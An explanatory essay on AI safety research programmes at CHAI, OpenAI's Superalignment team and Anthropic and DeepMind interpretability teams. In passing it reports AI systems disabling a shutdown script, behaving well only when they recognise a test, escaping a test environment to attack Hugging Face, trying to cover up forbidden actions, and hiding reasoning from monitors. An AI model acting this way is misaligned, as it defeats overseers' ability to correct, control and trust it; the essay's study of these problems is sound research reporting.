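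Russell accepts this and calls the result a partial solution, but he thinks it has still "taken a bite out of" the shutdown problem, because researchers can now say which assumptions have to hold. CHAI has also looked for ways to keep a machine from becoming too sure. In its work on inverse reward design, the machine treats its designers' stated objective as good evidence only for conditions like those they trained it in. A delivery robot trained on dry roads would then be cautious on ice. Russell has also asked whether a universal prior could be broad enough never to rule out what people really want. He suspects that a machine with a weaker prior might be safer but less useful.

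This reasonably answers a theoretical objection, but a practical one remains. The robot in the example has an explicit probability that its designers could inspect and correct. A large neural network usually doesn't, and Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes such networks as working "according to unknown principles". The basic theory also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. Without that assumption, a machine could raise its score by changing what people want to something easier to satisfy.

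### From robots to language models

Until 2020, CHAI's research stayed close to this idea. Russell's report for that year highlighted eleven lines of research, not counting books, and seven of them developed assistance games or ways of learning preferences from behaviour. Most of the examples were about robots.

The range of research then widened. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) records 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. One, on the advantages of assistance games over simpler ways of learning what people want, won a workshop prize. Others had little to do with the theory, including a test of language models' knowledge across many subjects and several papers on image recognition by the student Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

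OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Russell's 2023 report still puts assistance games first among CHAI's research areas, but it separately lists eleven student papers and drafts, and none of them has the term in its title. Three concern learning goals from human feedback, two concern the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and one compares language models with people at predicting the next piece of a text. The social media work is still related to assistance games. One of those papers addresses the assumption that preferences are stable by estimating how far such algorithms change users' preferences and proposing a penalty for doing so.

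More recent work on CHAI's news page is similarly mixed. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced flattery in language models by penalising it with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity. Freedman and the philosopher Wesley Holliday argued that developers should draw on theories of voting when they train a model on feedback from people who disagree.

Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and two colleagues returned to a problem much like the off-switch game. They built a set of test environments in which an AI system must learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. They also studied whether a system that has learned the wrong goal can avoid harm by asking for help when it is uncertain, and found that it mostly can, although current methods have substantial weaknesses. The old objection still applies, because a system that is confidently wrong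 won't ask for help.

Many students therefore kept working on the underlying question of how a machine should act when it doesn't know what people want, but fewer continued to use Russell's mathematics. At least one current student, Cassidy Laidlaw, is still trying to solve assistance games on a larger scale. The call for posters for the 2026 workshop lists fifteen suggested topics. One covers both assistance games and human-AI collaboration, and the others include language-model safety, interpretability and AI governance.

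### Where the students went

CHAI's alumni list gives later employers for 15 former doctoral students. Some entries are probably out of date.

| Destination | Former students |
|---|---|
| Companies | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| Nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
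| Universities | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |

Former postdocs have become professors at Oregon State University and the University of Southern California. Among the faculty, Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, around the time CHAI started, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths stayed part of CHAI after leaving Berkeley for Princeton. An institute that employs its own researchers would normally lose someone who took a post elsewhere.

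This is probably CHAI's best result, judged by Open Philanthropy's aim of building a field. Gleave's career shows how a student project can outgrow the centre. While he was a student, he and his colleagues trained simulated players to beat strong opponents by behaving almost at random. A larger team then beat Go programs that were better than any human, using a strategy that no human player would fall for. Gleave's nonprofit, founded in 2022, has continued this research. The funding announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* exceeds all of Open Philanthropy's known grants for CHAI combined.

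CHAI can't take credit for every career on the list. Sadigh was already four years into her doctorate when CHAI opened, and Filan was studying the risks of self-modifying AI in 2016. The graduates also didn't necessarily continue working on the centre's theory. Hadfield-Menell did more than any other student to develop assistance games, but the 2023 papers from his MIT laboratory, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, included one on provoking language models into bad behaviour and another on how well image generators imitate human artists.

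### Short papers and slow questions

Critics often complain that universities reward work on problems a researcher can finish and publish quickly. Doctoral students need papers to graduate and find jobs, and their supervisors need papers to win grants. A student who spends three years on a question and has nothing to publish will struggle to graduate or find a job, even if the question was a good one.

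CHAI's record gives the complaint some support. The group, which has about 25 doctoral students, produced 54 papers in 18 months, or three a month. In 2020 Russell set out several basic questions for the future, including whether designers of assistance-game machines can safely build perception separately from decision-making, and whether the universal prior exists. He also hoped to work with MIRI on a theory of machines that are part of the world they reason about. Judging by their titles, the papers CHAI listed over the next three years rarely return to these questions.

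A series of short papers can add up to a long project. The first assistance games had one person who never made mistakes. Later papers, often by different students, allowed for people who are unsure of their own preferences, give unreliable instructions or behave in ways that no simple model captures. Each step was small enough for a conference paper, and together the steps took up much of CHAI's first four years.

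The need to publish can help get foundational work finished. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs able to read each other's code could learn to cooperate, even if each would cooperate only if it knew the other would. That condition could lead to an endless regress, and the researchers had trouble making their argument rigorous enough for peer review. Andrew Critch began work at MIRI on a formal proof for programs with limited computing power, finished the review process at CHAI and published the proof in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

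CHAI also chose to aim most of its papers at the most selective conferences, because Russell wanted his approach to become normal in mainstream AI. He argued that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". Publication pressure can't be the only reason students moved towards language models, since these had become the most important AI systems in the world. Even MIRI, which had no need to publish, abandoned its main research programme after three years.

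The incentives therefore seem to have affected how much researchers attempted at a time more than which subjects they chose. They do most harm to work on questions that nobody knows how to break into smaller ones, and the universal prior may be one of these. A tenured professor can take on such a question because he won't be dismissed for publishing nothing for five years. But Russell was also trying to persuade other people. In the year to April 2023 he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and met officials from several governments, which can't have left much time for a problem that might take ten years.

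## OpenAI's safety teams: a four-year plan that ended within one year

A company that trains leading AI models has far more compute than a university group like CHAI, and its researchers can study new models before outsiders see them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a safety problem it hoped to solve in four years. Ten months later, it disbanded the team it had set up to lead the work.

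OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but no rater could reliably check a million lines of complicated code for a hidden flaw. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets a goal of solving the "core technical challenges" by about July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Other staff continued to work on the safety of current products.

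The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast amount of compute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. The last few per cent matter a great deal. However fast the machines are, the same staff can produce at most ten times as much if they still have to do a tenth of the work, and at most a thousand times as much if they do a thousandth.

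An automated researcher has to be trustworthy before people can rely on its AI safety work. OpenAI planned to use other AI systems to help people check the researcher's answers, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside its neural network. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI would consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

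### What 20 per cent meant

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The amount depended on what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. The wording also didn't specify how much the team would get each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites an anonymous source who said the team never learned which of several readings was right. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical company that had secured 100,000 chips.

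| Reading | Chips in each of years 1–3 | Chips in year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5 per cent a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1 per cent a year, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

If OpenAI was free to leave most of the compute to the final year, it could have given the team almost none until the summer of 2026 and still kept its promise. It had also promised the compute to the problem rather than specifically to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise.

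All of Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later investigation by The New Yorker, which put the team's share at 1–2 per cent. Even that didn't break the promise on the most lenient reading, but a team can't plan large experiments around chips that may arrive in three years' time.

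### How the team lost the argument for compute

OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, according to Kahn's sources, so a four-year commitment would go through about sixteen budget reviews. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

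In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. Five of them said the team's compute shortage got worse after he stopped working there, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the shortage did begin that early, losing Sutskever can't be the main explanation for it, and the team was probably already losing out to projects that would help OpenAI sooner.

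Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name but did not say how large it was. He resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure, and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures were strong evidence of a change at the company. Sutskever and Leike could have switched to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, and they were leaving what Salib considered arguably the best place in the world to study the problem they cared about most. He concluded that they would have left only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting the research. The argument fits Leike, who said much the same, but is less convincing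 for Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive and had not worked there for six months.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and much more attention to models under development than to theories about future ones. That may well have been a good way to make the next model safer, but OpenAI had given the Superalignment team a different job.

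Unlike a foundation that has paid out a grant, OpenAI kept control of the chips it had promised the Superalignment team, and the team had no way to enforce the promise. MIRI's leaders also ended a research programme early, but they did so because they had lost faith in it, whereas Superalignment's leaders had not lost faith in theirs.

### The experiment the team finished

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published the team's best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model, which did not exist.

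The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it inevitably got wrong. Then they trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. The larger model might learn to copy the small model's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and do better than the small model. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do.

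Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the large model gets 90 per cent with perfect supervision. If the large model gets 75 per cent when trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. Burns and colleagues call this fraction the "performance gap recovered", which is zero when the large model does only as well as its supervisor.

The largest models in the experiment used about ten million times as much compute in initial training as the smallest. On 22 standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as the much older GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With this change, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

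The method did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, although students closer in ability to their supervisors could recover more than 40 per cent. Training in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped. The hardest task was predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent. This is the most worrying result, because OpenAI used such predictions to train ChatGPT to behave as people want.

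When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's errors. On the language tests, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student's answers against correct ones, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

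Burns and colleagues also point out two ways their test may be too easy. GPT-4 had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the later training only had to bring out what it had already learned. A superhuman model might have no such examples to learn from. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting human behavior, so it could copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could copy GPT-2's. It might then learn to report what people believe instead of what is true, which is the failure ARC described with its tampered security camera.

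The experiment took months rather than years and needed no human raters for each new test, so other researchers could repeat and extend it quickly. It gave them a way to measure progress on one part of the problem the team had planned to solve in four years, though it didn't solve that problem. The team did this work without its full share of compute, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

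Because the team had published its work, research on the question could continue after the team ended. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of when a student can outperform its teacher. For one class of problems and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student's advantage is at least as large as a measure of how much the two disagree. It also warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors, as Burns and colleagues had found.

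### Teams with different jobs

News reports often list Superalignment with several other teams that OpenAI later closed or reorganised. Most of those teams had shorter-term or less technical duties, so changes to them don't necessarily mean that long-term research stopped.

| Team | Main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Long-term research on controlling systems smarter than people | Disbanded in May 2024 |
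| AGI Readiness | Policy and preparation for advanced AI | Ended in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission, by one account | Disbanded by February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Safety of models and products | Moved under a research executive in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks before release | Lost its head in mid-2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

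OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, Brundage thought he could be more effective outside OpenAI. A colleague who had worked with him on policy and governance also left, giving his departure and the team's closure as reasons.

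Mission Alignment is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI describing the team's work more technically, as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team had seven employees, less than a third as many as Superalignment had when it ended, so it could hardly have taken over the whole programme. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company in July 2026.

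The Preparedness team's work was always closer to product testing. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team to look for catastrophic risks in models before OpenAI released them (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). OpenAI moved him to another research role the following year.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

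The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the two sides agree on much of the arrangement. Different senior staff handle areas such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree partly about whether this still counts as a team. The work continued, and most of it was testing rather than long-term research.

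### Safety staff inside research, or separate from it

A month earlier, OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under one leader. WIRED reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Brockman similarly called for "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

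There is a good practical argument for having safety researchers work with engineers instead of in a central team. Someone who joins a project at the start can suggest a safer training method, while someone who sees only the finished model can do little except ask for a delay. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Safety researchers also need to know how engineers built a model, which they learn more easily by working with them.

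Critics quoted by The Next Web object that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or stop a product than one that reports directly to the company's top leadership. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If Glaese thinks a model is too dangerous to release, she therefore has to persuade the executive responsible for research, who has good reasons to want it finished.

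OpenAI's behaviour since the merger doesn't clearly support either side. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. The new structure evidently did not prevent a delay, but OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. In October, a dispute broke out over the firing of three safety team members who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. A separate safety department would not have protected them if the same executives could still fire them.

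Most of this argument concerns release decisions. Long-term researchers rarely need to block a product, but they need uninterrupted time, which working closely with product teams can take away. Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. If a researcher spends three weeks checking each release, two releases a year would leave 46 weeks for other work, while twelve would leave only 16.

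A separate team avoids this problem only if it has its own resources. Superalignment had its own leaders, goal and staff, but had to ask the company's executives for compute every quarter. A team within the research division could be better protected if executives reserved people and chips for long-term research and didn't divert them to other work. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI does this.

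### What became of the long-term questions

Many of the people who had worked on these questions left, including at least five of the twelve who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, Sutskever and Leike among them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of about 30 employees concerned with AGI safety remained that August. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. Both the estimate and the description come from one critical former employee. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

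Kokotajlo also said that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so part of the research continued without the Superalignment name. OpenAI still had a head of alignment in 2026 and teams working on the alignment of its most powerful models. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a WIRED report that those teams were going through a "messy reorganization" that summer. Frequent reorganisations especially disrupt slow research, because a new manager may want to change the questions before the team has answered the old ones.

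Some newer work is also aimed beyond the next release. After stepping down as head of Preparedness, Scandinaro began to study the implications of AI that can repeatedly improve itself. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a fellowship for outside researchers to work independently on safety and alignment.

OpenAI also kept the idea of an automated researcher, but with a broader purpose. Dataconomy reports that Chen told staff OpenAI was "advancing work toward an automated scientist". He also said that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research and that putting research into products sped up feedback. An automated scientist could work on alignment, but it could also help OpenAI build more capable models. Superalignment's plan was to give alignment researchers a large reserve of compute for their automated researcher. OpenAI does not appear to have promised any later safety team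 a fixed share of its compute or given one the 2027 deadline.

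## Anthropic's interpretability team: basic research that moved to an 18-month horizon

A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked for about five years on the basic question of how a neural network computes its outputs, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Anthropic's team was pursuing the most ambitious form of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an output. As testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2021 paper compared the task to turning a finished program back into source code that people can read. The researchers hoped this might even reveal dangers in powerful models before anyone built them.

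In December 2026, the team announced that over the previous year it had shifted its focus toward research likely to help AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

### From neurons to features

A language model processes text through a series of layers, which contain thousands of units called neurons. For each piece of text, a neuron produces a number called its activation. Before leading Anthropic's interpretability research, Chris Olah studied single neurons in image-recognition networks at OpenAI with Nick Cammarata. A neuron is simplest to interpret if it responds to one concept, but a famous neuron in one of these networks responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

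The leading explanation was superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a combination of neurons and lets the combinations overlap. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a page, with one neuron on each axis. Three arrows of length 1, spaced at equal angles around the centre, can then represent "cat", "car" and "tree". When only a cat is present, the activations lie at the tip of the cat arrow. The signal along that arrow is 1, and along each of the others it is −0.5, which the network can ignore because it is negative. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts if only one is present at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, the signal for each falls to 0.5. A real network has room for far more overlapping concepts, and any one text involves few of them.

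Researchers call such a combination a feature. To find features, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers and rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of the numbers in the list. The penalty pushes nearly all the numbers to zero, so each text activates only a few features. Researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can check the name by strengthening the feature and seeing how the model's output changes.

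In 2023 Anthropic's researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A year later they trained an autoencoder with room for 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

The method scaled up, but it lost a lot of information. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that when a single layer's activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features in several layers interact could lose even more information. The features an autoencoder finds may be real, but the list is too incomplete to rule out a hidden plan.

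### Tracing one behaviour

Once researchers have identified a model's features, they can trace how some strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuits Updates* for a case in which a model withholds information. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

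Goel and colleagues traced the wrong answers to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. When the model is about to answer, it forms a "query", and each earlier position has a "key". The better a key matches the query, the more the model takes from that position. In the harmful versions, features that detect harm were active in the keys and a refusal feature was active in the query. Together they lowered the score of the correct answer, so the parts of the network that normally select it failed to do so.

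When the researchers suppressed that single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. This tested their explanation, because suppressing a feature that merely accompanied the wrong answers would have changed little. But the questions were very simple, and the researchers asked readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

This kind of work was also slow. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that each prompt took a few hours of effort, even if it was only tens of words long. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

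### Why Anthropic kept paying for it

Anthropic does not appear to have published the team's size or compute budget, so outsiders can't say what the research cost. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly supported the work. He credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the "black box", and has called understanding how models think a task of "overriding importance". Olah still led the team when he commented on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* in 2025. Superalignment had no comparable ally after Sutskever left OpenAI.

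Anthropic described interpretability as one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", within a portfolio that also included monitoring and work on its models' character. The company could tolerate slow progress on interpretability because it did not rely on that research alone. The team also published work along the way in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists two papers and a set of smaller updates for October 2025 alone.

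Working inside the company had scientific advantages too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes part of the success of Lindsey's group to the fact that it was among the first to study the insides of new models and had private records of how they were trained. University researchers can run the same methods on openly available models, but they can't examine an unreleased Claude model. This access also made the team useful for checking Anthropic's products, so the company had reason both to keep the team and to redirect its work.

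### The change announced in December 2026

Much of the new work meets needs that Anthropic already has. Developers often check a model by reading its output, including the reasoning it writes before an answer, but this works only if the model writes down the thinking that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

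Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. To prevent similar incidents, investigators need to know whether the model misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, and they may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone.

Other reasons come from the research itself. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Training meant to shape Claude's character has often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team wants to understand why, so it is keeping some basic research on how models think and how training carries over to new situations.

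*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the translation tools, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild activations accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

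Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, describes a test with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers decoded the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, into a text description. It gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme and "habit" as a fallback. They then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed the related words too, and used the edited version to change the planned rhyme.

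Reading a plan this way is much quicker than tracing features by hand, but the decoded description of the couplet doesn't explain how the network arrived at its plan. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found which parts of the model produced a wrong answer.

The description may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a false sentence can remain if the rest of the text is enough to rebuild the activation. They checked their main findings with independent methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

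Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's internal state is pushing it towards. It averages, over many texts, how small changes inside the model affect its later output. Some of those measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into groups and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

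Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Google DeepMind's earlier turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was one of the founders of the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda had come to think that the most ambitious version of the work was probably dead.

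Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year it tried to reduce the error in the rebuilt activations, but could not tell how useful a given reduction was. It then tried using the autoencoders for practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from a few clear features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but it mostly did not. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge also went badly. But the autoencoders worked well for generating possible explanations that nobody had thought of, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

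An example from Anthropic also influenced the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Lindsey's group weakened that recognition with a steering vector. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from the activations during the tests. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, despite years of work on them. Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that near-complete understanding had been useless for the task.

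Some problems needed no access to activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether the maths or the shutdown came first. When they told it plainly that shutdown had priority, it complied every time. This is good evidence for trying simple methods first. But Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative, so reading it may not solve such problems in later models.

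DeepMind's researchers now choose a measurable task that stands in for a long-term goal. When they explore freely, they try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, a much longer horizon than Anthropic's 18 months. They say an additional researcher would probably do more good working on something other than full understanding, but they don't say that attempts at it should stop.

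### Researchers who kept the original aim

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who helped write Superalignment's weak-to-strong paper, replied to the pessimists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He argues that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, and they are more likely to notice if it is about to fail. He compares simpler methods to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away.

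Gao and colleagues at OpenAI try to make the problem easier by building models that are simpler inside. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models with the great majority of connections between neurons set to zero, which leaves far fewer routes to trace. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao reports explaining behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But this required training new models, and nobody has shown that the technique can explain an existing commercial one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

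A reader replied to Gao that complete human understanding is unattainable, because a model absorbs more detail than any person can hold in mind. Networks also repair themselves. If researchers disable one part to study it, other parts may take over, making the experiment's result misleading. Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that a line of research is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its present results look very limited. Practical detectors may help only up to a point, because developers who train a model against a detector may teach it to hide from that detector.

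In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network he and Olah had studied. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. After some ordinary changes to the network's design, Cammarata found that 99–100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative activations were counted separately.

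If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years on sparse autoencoders to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. But he describes this in his essay as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be partly right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a decision.

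The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Slow progress or company deadlines

DeepMind's account looks like ordinary scientific learning. Its team made predictions about sparse autoencoders, tested them and changed direction when several failed. But the results were evidence mainly against sparse autoencoders, and both Gao and Cammarata have pursued full understanding without relying on them.

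Anthropic's change is harder to classify, because many of Lindsey's reasons would apply even if the old research had been going well. The company would still have incidents to investigate and models whose written reasoning it trusted less. A team with early access to every new model will probably always have another urgent case, and it can neglect basic questions without anyone deciding to drop them.

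Critics of DeepMind's shift worry about this kind of narrowing. One, commenting on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with cheaper methods on practical tasks, the research that continues is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding.

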